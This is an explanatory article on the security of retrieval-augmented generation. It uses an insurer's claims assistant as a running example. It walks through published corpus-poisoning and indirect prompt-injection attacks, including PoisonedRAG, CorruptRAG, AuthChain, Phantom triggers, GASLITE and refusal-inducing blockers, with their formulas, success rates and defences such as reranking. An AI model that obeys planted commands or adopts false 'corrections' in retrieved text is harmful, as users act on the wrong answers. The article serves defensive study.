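# Security of retrieval-augmented generation: poisoned documents, live data sources and tool connectors

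## What is a retrieval pipeline, and who can write to it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a user's question and gives it to a language model to answer from. A model without retrieval can draw only on its training data, which may be months or years old, while a model with retrieval can use this morning's version of a company handbook. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They considered it an advantage that such a system's memory is "human-writable", since an operator can change the answers by editing documents. This also creates the security problem, because anyone who can write to the documents can influence the answers, and in many systems that includes people the operator has never met.

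An insurer might give its claims staff an AI assistant. The assistant can read an internal wiki that sets out what each policy covers and a shared mailbox that customers and repair firms write to. It can also search the web, open tickets in the claims system and send email. It does all this through connectors, software that lets a model read from or act on another system. Connectors often use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A claims handler asks the assistant whether the standard home policy covers a burst pipe.

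### From document to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of producing an answer into six stages. The process starts with the sources, which are wiki pages, emails and web pages as their writers left them. The collection the system retrieves from is called its corpus.

Ingestion and indexing come next. Software extracts the text, cuts it into passages (or chunks) and stores each passage as one unit. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The software also computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For the insurer's web searches, a search engine has already done the crawling and indexing, and the assistant takes what the engine returns.

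The third stage is retrieval. The retriever computes an embedding for the question too, and then looks for the passages whose embeddings point in most nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. This example uses three numbers per embedding, but real embeddings have many more. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampered passages, uses 384. Suppose the burst-pipe question has the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5.

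| Passage | Embedding | Length | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on water damage | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Email about a storm-damaged roof | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Wiki page on staff parking | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0/25 = 0 |

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, the top k. With k = 2, it picks the water-damage page and the roof email. Suppose a stranger then sends the mailbox a message about burst pipes, and its embedding is (4, 8, 1), with length 9. Its similarity to the question is 44/45, or 0.98, so it takes first place and the roof email drops out. Any score above the roof email's 0.64 would have got it in, because a new passage has to beat only the weakest of the current top k. Protection therefore depends on how many good passages already closely match the question, and a corpus of millions offers less of it than its size suggests.

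Many systems add a keyword search. Microsoft, for instance, describes the index behind its office assistant, 365 Copilot, as both lexical and semantic, so it matches words as well as meanings. Some systems also run a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retrieved passages before the language model receives them.

In context assembly, the fourth stage, software combines the operator's instructions, the handler's question and the chosen passages into a single text, the context. As *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out, a typical system treats all retrieved text uniformly at this point, so it handles the insurer's own policy page and the stranger's email in the same way. An attacker can also alter the passages directly at this stage. *In RAG We Trust?* models someone who controls a cache or serving layer and rewrites passages after retrieval, which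 an inspection of the index would not reveal.

The last two stages are generation, in which the model reads the context and writes an answer, and response, in which the system shows that answer to the handler. For the insurer, the response may also be an action, such as creating a ticket or sending an email. Xu and colleagues also place remediation here, which means tracing a bad answer to the passage that caused it and removing that passage.

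### Who can write to each source

An attacker can get through this pipeline without touching the model. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoning with a single document, the attacker needs only a way to insert or change a document, and no access to the model's weights, the system prompt, the retriever or the servers. Its public examples are Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and manipulated search rankings, and its private ones are company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) adds automated ingestion channels and the compromise of the indexing software itself. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) also includes insiders, who can add documents without tricking anyone. Some services hold many customers' documents in one store, where text from one customer may turn up in answers to another.

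The table below applies this to the insurer. The company is invented, so the entries on writers and review are assumptions. The timings are based on real products. Those for the wiki and mailbox come from Microsoft's documentation, and those for a corpus that the operator indexes itself come from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The web timings come from Google and Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed*.

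| Source | Who can write to it | Review before the model can read it | How soon the model can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wiki | Staff and contractors with edit rights; anyone who steals one of their accounts | The page's owner approves new pages; edits to existing pages go live at once | New documents daily, edits immediately (Microsoft); after the next sync (AWS) |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | A spam and malware filter | Near real time for a user's own mailbox (Microsoft) |
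| Web search | Anyone who can publish a page, post a review or edit a public wiki | None by the insurer; the search engine decides what to rank | Minutes for some news sites, otherwise hours to weeks (Search Engine Land); a few days to a few weeks for a crawl (Google) |

The mailbox is the riskiest source because anyone can send email to it and new messages quickly become available for retrieval. A spam filter looks for junk and malicious attachments, and a polite email containing a false sentence about burst pipes is neither. Microsoft lists shared mailboxes as unsupported in its semantic index, so the insurer would need its own connector. If that connector searched the mailbox afresh for each question, new emails would be retrievable immediately. The mailbox and the web are both live sources, meaning their content can change without review between one question and the next. The wiki is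 less safe than it looks, because under the insurer's rules an edit to an approved page enters the index at once, without review by the page's owner.

On the web, the ranking step may not keep out a planted page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC journalist named Germain describes publishing an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot dog eating. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to anyone who asked. No other page competed on that topic, so the test is weak evidence about well-covered subjects. But an insurer's staff ask many questions about obscure subjects, such as small repair firms.

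Research on defences has not focused on the part of the pipeline where most studied attacks begin. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence first acts. They found that 42 of the attacks begin with what goes into the corpus, compared with only four of the defences.

### What an attacker wants, and what he plants

The same survey classifies attacks by the traditional security properties of integrity, availability and confidentiality. For the insurer, a loss of integrity is a wrong answer, so the handler tells a customer that burst pipes are excluded or reads out a fraudster's number as the claims line.

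A loss of availability means that the user gets no answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming, and shows that one planted document can lead a system to reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. A repair firm with a long record of complaints might well prefer such a refusal to a flattering lie, because language models often decline to answer and a refusal contains nothing to fact-check.

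The attacker's remaining goal is to leak data, such as by having a customer's claim file sent to an outsider's inbox. The assistant's ability to send email matters a great deal here because it gives the attacker a way to get the data out. An attacker who can question the system may also extract private documents without planting any text, by choosing the questions well.

An attacker plants either a false statement or an instruction. A false statement misleads a model that is answering from the documents, as its operator wants. An instruction hidden in a document works only if the model follows it as if the user had given it, a failure known as indirect prompt injection. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, note that injected documents can serve either function, and neither kind is tied to a single goal. Shafran and colleagues, for example, jammed systems both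 with an explicit order to ignore the other passages and with text that contained no order.

Researchers define indirect prompt injection differently. Shafran and colleagues include all poisoning of RAG systems, while Zou and colleagues treat the two as separate, partly because detectors built to spot instructions work well against injected commands but miss false statements that contain no instructions. The narrower usage is more helpful because training might teach a model never to follow instructions in an email, but the model would still treat the email's account of the policy as true.

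### Poisoning a corpus and poisoning training data

Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that the system retrieves them and answers as the attacker wants. It differs from training-data poisoning, which changes the model's weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 250 poisoned documents. Every model learned to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team also planted a backdoor that switched the model's language, and its effect faded only slowly when they continued training on clean data.

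Poisoning a corpus can change a system's answers without changing the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues showed the same effect with unpoisoned documents. They took 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. Without retraining, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 12% with the 2018 index.

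So deleting a poisoned document should end its effect, which is the best feature of this design for the defender, but copies can remain. On AWS's service, a deleted file stays in the index until the next sync, and an operator who removes a whole data source can choose a "Retain" setting that keeps its embeddings. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. The insurer's assistant can also create copies itself. Once it has pasted a false statement into a ticket or an email, a later question may retrieve the statement from there.

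### What the attacker knows

Nearly every attack requires the attacker to have some idea of what users will ask. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker knows only the target question and cannot read the corpus, query the model or inspect the retriever. In their white-box setting, he also has the retriever's parameters, which is plausible because many products use a retriever that anyone can download. In the setting of Shafran and colleagues, the attacker does not know the model, the retriever or k, but he can query the system as often as he likes and revise his document after each reply.

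An attacker is more likely to know the exact question in a claims department, where the same few questions recur all day, than with a chatty user. Part of the question may also be enough. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 162 long queries, with about eleven significant words each, and planted five documents per query in a collection of 5,183. When the documents contained two randomly chosen words from the query, at least one of the five reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. The collection is small, and planted documents would face more competition in a larger one, but these attackers knew nothing about the retriever.

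A more ambitious attacker targets a topic rather than a single question, and tries to influence the answer to any question about one repair firm, for example. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 have a broad aim like this, either to influence answers to unknown future questions or to extract unknown records in bulk. Only two of the 56 defence papers address attacks with such broad aims.

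### Three numbers for judging attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. If an attacker targets 100 questions and the assistant gives the intended answer to 60, the rate is 60%. Sung and colleagues instead count how often planted text reaches the top ten, where it may still not affect the model's answer.

The measured success rate of a poisoning attack depends on how success is judged. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) planted one poisoned passage for each question and scored the same 100 answers in two ways. Sixty answers contained the attacker's chosen words. A second language model judged that 35 endorsed the false claim and rated another nine uncertain. Word matching also counts answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it.

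Filters are also measured by their miss rate, the share of poisoned passages they let through, and their false-positive rate, the share of clean passages they wrongly remove. A stricter threshold generally lowers the miss rate and raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the insurer's index holds 100,000 clean passages and five poisoned ones, and a filter has a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It removes four of the poisoned passages and 1,000 clean ones, and the poisoned passage that remains may be enough to change an answer.

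These rates mean little without the conditions under which they were measured. Xu and colleagues compared four well-known evaluations and concluded that their headline results cannot be ranked, because the attackers had different access, budgets and definitions of success.

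## How does a planted document change an answer?

A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever picks it for the user's question and the language model then takes its answer from it rather than from the other passages in the context. Zou and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonedRAG, around these two requirements, and many later attacks keep its structure and improve one part.

### PoisonedRAG

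The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each. He can add a few texts to the corpus D, and Γ stands for the set of all the texts he adds. He wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted texts in it, top-k(…) is the set of passages the retriever picks from it, and LLM(…) is the answer the model gives after reading them. The bracket is 1 if that answer is the attacker's and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

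An outsider can't solve this problem directly because he can't test his texts on the system. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions that an attacker can work on one text at a time. The retrieval condition is that the text's embedding must be close enough to the question's for the text to rank in the top k. The generation condition is that a model given only this text must produce the false answer. The generation condition only approximates real use, where the context usually holds other passages too, but a text that produces the false answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

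The two conditions can pull against each other. A bare copy of the question would sit at the top of the ranking and contain no answer at all. So the attack splits each planted text P into two parts and joins them end to end:

P = S ⊕ I

S gets the text retrieved, and I carries the false answer.

The attacker first uses a language model to help write I, the text that leads to the false answer. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question and the false answer and asked for about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. They tested the result on a model and tried again if it failed, which took between one and three attempts on average. When the question was who runs OpenAI and the false answer was Tim Cook, GPT-4 wrote a short news item about Cook leaving Apple for the job.

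In the black-box setting, S is simply the question itself. The attacker knows nothing about how the retriever computes embeddings, but any useful retriever must place a text close to a near-copy of itself, so the question is a safe choice whatever the retriever is. Adding I moves the embedding away a little, though not far, because I is about the same subject. And a question asserts nothing, so it doesn't interfere with the false answer that follows. (It does give filters something to look for.)

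Zou and colleagues tested whether both parts were needed by planting each one alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, five copies of S took all of the top five places but produced the false answer for 3% of questions. Texts made of I alone took about half of those places and produced the false answer for 69%. Texts combining both parts took 96% of the places and produced it for 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, I alone was enough. Those questions are long and specific, so a text that answers one probably repeats most of its wording.

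Copying the question into a planted text works less reliably when the rest of the text is off topic. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) took toxic statements unrelated to the question, filled out each text by repeating the question, and planted one text per question among 8.8 million passages. The planted text reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of questions, depending on which of nine retrievers they used. The rate was lowest with ANCE. With the same retriever and collection, about 91% of Zou and colleagues' texts reached the top five, and much of that gap is probably because their texts were on topic. The rate was highest with Contriever, Zou and colleagues' default, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually easy to attack.

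In the white-box setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can improve on the plain question:

S = argmax over S′ of sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

f_Q and f_T are the parts of the retriever that turn questions and passages into embeddings. Starting from the question, the attacker swaps words one after another, using the retriever's gradients to find the swaps that raise the similarity most. This took about 26 seconds per text and bought very little. On Natural Questions the planted texts' share of the top five rose from 96% to 100%, and the success rate stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA success actually fell, from 99% to 94%, perhaps because the swaps damaged the meaning. Access to the retriever matters much more to an attacker who doesn't know the exact question.

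The main black-box results, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, were these:

| Question set | Passages in the corpus | Correct answers without an attack | False answers with five planted texts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web search queries) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Each row covers 100 questions with short factual answers. The black-box attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions across eight models, including GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama 2. These are early results, on models from 2023 or before. The set-up also favored the attacker, because the system read five passages and the attacker planted five, so planted passages could fill the entire context.

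When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, they counted slightly fewer successful attacks than automatic word matching had. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%, partly because the text generator had sometimes set its false claim in "an alternate universe" and GPT-4 repeated that qualification. An operator would have trouble noticing the attack from answers to other questions. When the researchers asked the poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions, it retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

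### When five passages get in, and when one does

Suppose an attacker has planted five texts about burst pipes for the insurer's assistant, which reads the five passages with the highest similarity scores. The scores below are invented. Both columns include the same planted texts and differ only in the insurer's own coverage of the subject.

| Place | Thinly covered subject | Well-covered subject |
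|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted, 0.95 | Wiki page, 0.97 |
| 2 | Planted, 0.91 | Wiki page, 0.96 |
| 3 | Planted, 0.90 | Planted, 0.95 |
| 4 | Planted, 0.89 | Wiki page, 0.94 |
| 5 | Planted, 0.88 | Wiki page, 0.93 |
| 6 (not read) | Wiki page, 0.86 | Wiki page, 0.92 |

In the left-hand column, all five passages in the model's context agree. The model's training is unlikely to cover this insurer's policy wording, so it has little basis for rejecting them. In the right-hand column, the context contains one false text and four genuine pages.

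Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted passages among the five retrieved. On Natural Questions, with black-box texts, one planted passage produced the false answer for 48% of questions, two for 76%, three for 84%, four for 90% and five for 100%. A single planted passage produced the false answer far more often than it would under a majority vote, partly because clean passages often don't contain the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most of 50 questions from the same set, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant.

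For an attack with one planted text, the arithmetic is simple:

success rate = retrieval rate × adoption rate

The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which the planted text gets into the context. The adoption rate is the share of those questions for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The attack's success rate is the product of the two. With a retrieval rate of 0.95 and an adoption rate of 0.90, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Out of 1,000 questions, the planted text reaches the model for 950, and the model gives the attacker's answer for 855.

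When an attacker plants several texts, the chance that the model adopts the planted answer depends on how many of them reach the model. The attacker's overall success rate is therefore an average, weighted by how often each number of texts gets through. If all five reach the model for 80% of questions and only one does for the other 20%, Zou and colleagues' adoption rates (1.00 with five texts and 0.48 with one) give a success rate of 0.80 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.48 = 0.896.

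Halving either rate helps a defender equally. Chunking and reranking act mainly on the retrieval rate. The formula assumes that the system would never give the attacker's answer unless it was attacked. This is reasonable if that answer is an arbitrary falsehood, but wrong if it is a refusal, because systems often refuse without being attacked.

### One document against several

Planting five texts per question is laborious and conspicuous, so later researchers tried using only one. Zhang and colleagues first tested black-box PoisonedRAG with a single text. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, the text still reached the top five results for 99% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 69%. This implies that the model gave the planted answer about 70% of the time when the text was retrieved, so nearly all the room for improvement was in getting the model to accept the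 text.

The CorruptRAG attack keeps the question at the front of the planted text and rewrites the rest as a correction. The text gives the true answer, describes it as an error found in many outdated sources, and then presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. In a variant, a language model turns this template into ordinary prose. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

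With one planted text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions across three question sets and four GPT models, compared with 52% to 83% for the cut-down PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the template version had a retrieval rate of 98% and a success rate of 97%, so the model adopted the false answer almost every time it read the text. CorruptRAG also did better than a planted instruction to give the false answer, which succeeded for 64% to 95% of questions.

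A correction helps because it explains the disagreement. If four passages give one answer and a fifth gives another, the fifth seems wrong. But if the fifth adds that older sources are out of date, the other four are what one would expect to find, and their number no longer counts against it. Zhang and colleagues found that success hardly changed when the system read 30 passages instead of 5. PoisonedRAG's five texts, which do not discredit the others, succeeded for only 41% of HotpotQA questions when the system read 50 passages.

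This weakness is hard to train away because the assistant is often right to follow corrections. If the insurer changes its policy in March, the assistant should prefer the one page announcing the change to four older pages that contradict it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a test that planted invented amendment notices in a corpus of official UK building guidance, where real amendments override earlier text. All 18 answers repeated the invented notices, but the model did not always apply them and often still gave the correct measurement.

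*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents a different way to get a false answer adopted, an attack called AuthChain. The attack first breaks the question into what the user wants to know, the people or things involved and the relations between them. One language model writes a passage covering all of these, and another checks it for gaps and sends it back for revision, 1.3 times on average. The finished passage gives a complete argument for the false answer, while genuine passages may each hold only part of the true one. The attack then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. The passage doesn't need to copy the question word for word. Averaged over six models, one such document succeeded for 87% of questions on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions.

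The endorsement and date have a large effect by themselves. The same paper took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and falsified the answers in genuine documents about them. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, falsified documents without an endorsement or date misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions. Adding an institution's endorsement and a recent date raised this to 46%.

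AuthChain is less effective in conversation. When three rounds of related discussion came before the target question, its success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. The authors suspect that the earlier turns supplied some support for the true answer. Rephrasing the question made hardly any difference, which matters because real users seldom word a question exactly as an attacker expected. All these AuthChain rates come from word matching, so they may be somewhat too high.

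### Poison that waits for a trigger

The attacks described so far require the attacker to know the question in advance. A triggered attack requires only a word that users are likely to type, such as a brand name. The system retrieves the planted document only when a question contains that word, so an operator who tests with ordinary questions may see nothing wrong.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built such an attack with a single document. Repeating the trigger word many times was no use, since a passage made that way never reached the top results. They instead took a set of unrelated questions q₁ to qₙ, made a second copy of each with the trigger added, and searched for a string of words that minimises

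L = (1/n) · Σⱼ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + trigger) ]

where p is the planted passage. L falls as the passage moves away from the plain questions and towards the ones with the trigger. Because the questions have nothing else in common, the string ends up matching the trigger and little besides.

The rest of the passage is a command, which makes Phantom a form of indirect prompt injection. One command was to write negatively about the brand or person named in the question. The command alone worked on two of the four small models tested. For the other two, the researchers had to add another string, optimised against the model itself, which raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points.

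The researchers tested this with Contriever on MS-MARCO's roughly eight million passages, using three triggers ("amazon", "lebron james" and "xbox") and 25 questions for each. The models gave the hostile answer for 80% to 96% of questions, and never did so without the planted document. The attacker had a copy of the retriever and, where necessary, of the model. The researchers also used Contriever to make a document for an attack on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product whose retriever they did not know. The document ranked first for a question about the Xbox, and the model followed the command. This was a demonstration and gives no success rate.

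BadRAG, another attack from 2024, works in much the same way. According to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it differs mainly in the formula that separates triggered questions from ordinary ones. BadRAG can also use a group of related terms as its trigger, so that the trigger is almost a topic. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attack on questions about the Republican Party, in which "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life" are all triggers.

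### Poison aimed at a topic

An attacker who wants to influence every question about a repair firm can't copy each question into a text, because he doesn't know what people will ask. He can guess at a sample, however, and aim for the middle of it. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, looks for a passage p that maximises

( (1/|Q|) · Σ emb(q) ) · emb(p)

The expression in brackets is the average embedding of the sample questions Q. Suppose two questions about water damage have the embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0). Their average points in the direction (1, 1, 0), and a passage with that embedding has a similarity of 0.99 to each question. If three questions have nothing in common, with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the best embedding for a single passage is (1, 1, 1). Its similarity to each question is only 0.58, and many genuine passages would score higher. An attacker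 can therefore target one topic much more easily than all questions at once.

A GASLITE passage opens with the attacker's message, followed by about a hundred optimised tokens that usually read as nonsense. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but doesn't need to see the corpus. To plant several passages, the attacker first sorts the sample questions into groups, then writes one passage for each group.

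Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight topics, such as Harry Potter, on MS-MARCO. They used half of the real questions on each topic to make the planted passages and kept the other half for testing. Ten passages, about one in a million in the corpus, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers. With Contriever, one passage reached the top ten every time. When the attack targeted questions of every kind, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them on most retrievers. These retrieval rates are upper limits on the attack's success rate, because the study did not measure how often a model would adopt the message.

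Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, report an attack that looks much stronger. They planted 100 texts among millions and targeted between 500 and 2,000 questions on varied subjects, succeeding for over 90%. With 2,000 questions, each text has to cover 20. The method sorts the questions into groups of similar meaning and nearly equal size, because one text works badly for an oversized group. It then uses the retriever's parameters to optimise one text per group.

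Two differences explain much of the contrast with GASLITE. The attacker in Geng and colleagues' UniC-RAG chooses the questions in advance, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on questions the attack had never used. UniC-RAG also pursues one goal for all its questions, such as adding a link to a malicious site, rather than a separate false answer for each. A single hidden instruction can achieve that goal whatever the user asks.

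Some topic attacks change the stance or emotional tone of answers instead of the facts. Xu and colleagues place Topic-FlipRAG in this group. Such attacks are hard to score, and would be hard for an operator to spot, because a slanted summary of a controversy may contain no false sentence.

### Documents that make the system refuse

A blocker document is meant to stop the system from answering. This is easier than getting the system to give a false answer, because the document doesn't have to make any particular claim believable. Operators may even instruct their models to refuse in some cases. Zou and colleagues, for example, told their models to say they didn't know when the passages didn't contain the answer.

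Phantom also tested refusal, using "iphone", "netflix" and "spotify" as triggers and a planted command to claim ignorance. None of the four models needed the extra optimised string. The paper reports how often each model refused with no attack, which is necessary for interpreting the results. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the Netflix questions rose from 12% to 93%. Gemma 7B refused 67% of the Spotify questions under attack and 57% without it, so the planted document added about nine percentage points.

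A blocker can also exploit safety training. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes MutedRAG, which plants text similar to the prompts people use to try to make a model break its rules. The model detects an apparent attempt at misuse and refuses to answer, even though the user's question was harmless. Models with stricter safeguards might therefore be easier to block.

### Images and knowledge graphs

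Some systems retrieve images along with text. The two conditions still apply, but the attacker can alter the image as well as the text. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that text is awkward to optimise because it changes only in whole tokens, while an attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts. That may be why broad attacks seem to work better with images. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2026) planted a single item that reduced a system's accuracy to 0% across all questions, whereas a single GASLITE passage aimed at questions of every kind never reached the top ten. Ha and colleagues' targeted attack, which tries to produce a chosen false answer to a chosen question, was less effective, succeeding for up to 56% of questions when the attacker had limited access.

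Other systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, a network of people, things and rules with labelled links between them. A language model usually extracts these links from the documents during indexing, so an attacker can corrupt a link by planting a document. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) describes this as disrupting the path of reasoning that leads to an answer. One false link can affect every question whose path includes it.

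This suggests that graphs should be easier to attack than text, and He registered that prediction before testing it. The test used LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves from both passages and a graph, with 150 questions about values in the UK building guidance. With five planted passages per question in both cases, the attack on the text succeeded for 33 questions and the attack on the graph for 22.

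Both figures are far below the 90% in the early experiments. The scoring was stricter, since an answer counted only if it contained the false value and left out the true one. Even a single planted passage reached the context every time, so failed retrieval does not explain the low figures. For most questions, the model did not adopt the false value.

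## Does poisoning still work against complete pipelines and current models?

The earliest poisoning experiments used a simple system in which the retriever passed its top five passages straight to the language model, each planted text entered the index whole, and the user asked the question in exactly the attacker's words. Commercial systems usually split documents into passages, many add keyword search or a reranker, and their users phrase questions in ways no attacker can fully predict. In some tests these additions cut the success rate of older attacks from about 90% to below 15%, but attacks designed to handle them recover most of that loss.

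Some recent tests are still simple. *ToxicRAG* (2026) took questions from Natural Questions, but its main test indexed only the 115 to 127 clean passages linked to the target questions, instead of the full collection of 2.7 million. This kept the passages that compete most strongly with the poisoned ones, and a separate experiment added background documents. Even so, a success rate from such a small index is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a company's whole archive.

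### How much correct text the corpus holds

The broadest comparison is RAG Security Bench, from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It ran 13 attacks through one system, with Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and five passages per question. Seven of the attacks aim for a chosen false answer, and the other six for a refusal. Each type of attack had 100 target questions, and a language model judged the answers. The benchmark used five standard question sets, and then expanded each one twice by adding a medium or a large number of texts that contain the correct answers. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

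| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original corpus, the retriever found only one correct passage for most questions, which left four places for planted ones. The expansions filled those places with correct passages that matched the question more closely than the planted ones. The prose version of CorruptRAG held up best, even though it lost slightly more places than PoisonedRAG, because a single passage with a claim that the others are out of date can succeed alone.

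In the original corpus, success stayed high for most attacks as the number of passages given to the model rose from 5 to 30. The extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded versions, longer lists included more planted texts but also more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. CorruptRAG was again the exception, and its success rose with longer lists on the medium expansion.

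An operator can apply this result by making sure the corpus has several documents that answer each important question. The insurer could do that for questions about burst pipes, but hardly for questions about every small repair firm.

The benchmark also failed to reproduce some earlier results. Phantom, which is activated by a trigger word, scored 0% on Natural Questions, and BadRAG scored 35%. According to the benchmark paper, its implementations of both attacks were faithful to the originals, so the attacks may depend heavily on the choice of trigger, retriever and model.

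### Splitting and reranking

Splitting a document can separate the part that gets a planted text retrieved from the part that carries the false answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the damage with a ratio:

signal retention = (similarity of the best piece to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

A ratio of 1 means that a document's best piece is as similar as the whole document, so splitting did no harm. Cutting 100 PoisonedRAG documents into 128-character pieces gave a median ratio of 0.32. At that ratio, a document with a similarity of 0.90 would have no piece above about 0.29. All 100 fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a piece. But 128 characters is about 20 words, and Lewis and colleagues used 100-word passages. With 512-character pieces the median was about 0.71, so splitting alone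 may do little harm to a short planted text in a system with passages of ordinary length.

Nie and colleagues compared a bare retriever with a pipeline that both splits and reranks. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The rate for Joint-GCG, which optimises a text against the retriever and the language model together, fell from 94% to 32%. The comparison added both steps at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The 88% also includes responses that contained both the attacker's answer and the correct one. These made up at least about a fifth of all responses, because 33% contained the correct answer and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

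There is better evidence on reranking alone. A retriever only compares embeddings, while a reranker processes the question and a passage together, word by word, so it can give a low score to a passage that repeats the question without fitting it. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* describes a test in which the retriever fetched 100 candidates and a small reranker chose five for the model. The researchers trained the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions and showed it no poisoned text. They also attached the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so that a planted text gained no advantage from already containing it. With 500 Natural Questions, five planted texts for each and Llama 3 8B as the model, the success rates were:

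| Attack | Retriever only | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85% | 27% |

The system also answered slightly more questions correctly when nobody attacked it (37% against 33%), so this protection costs the operator no accuracy.

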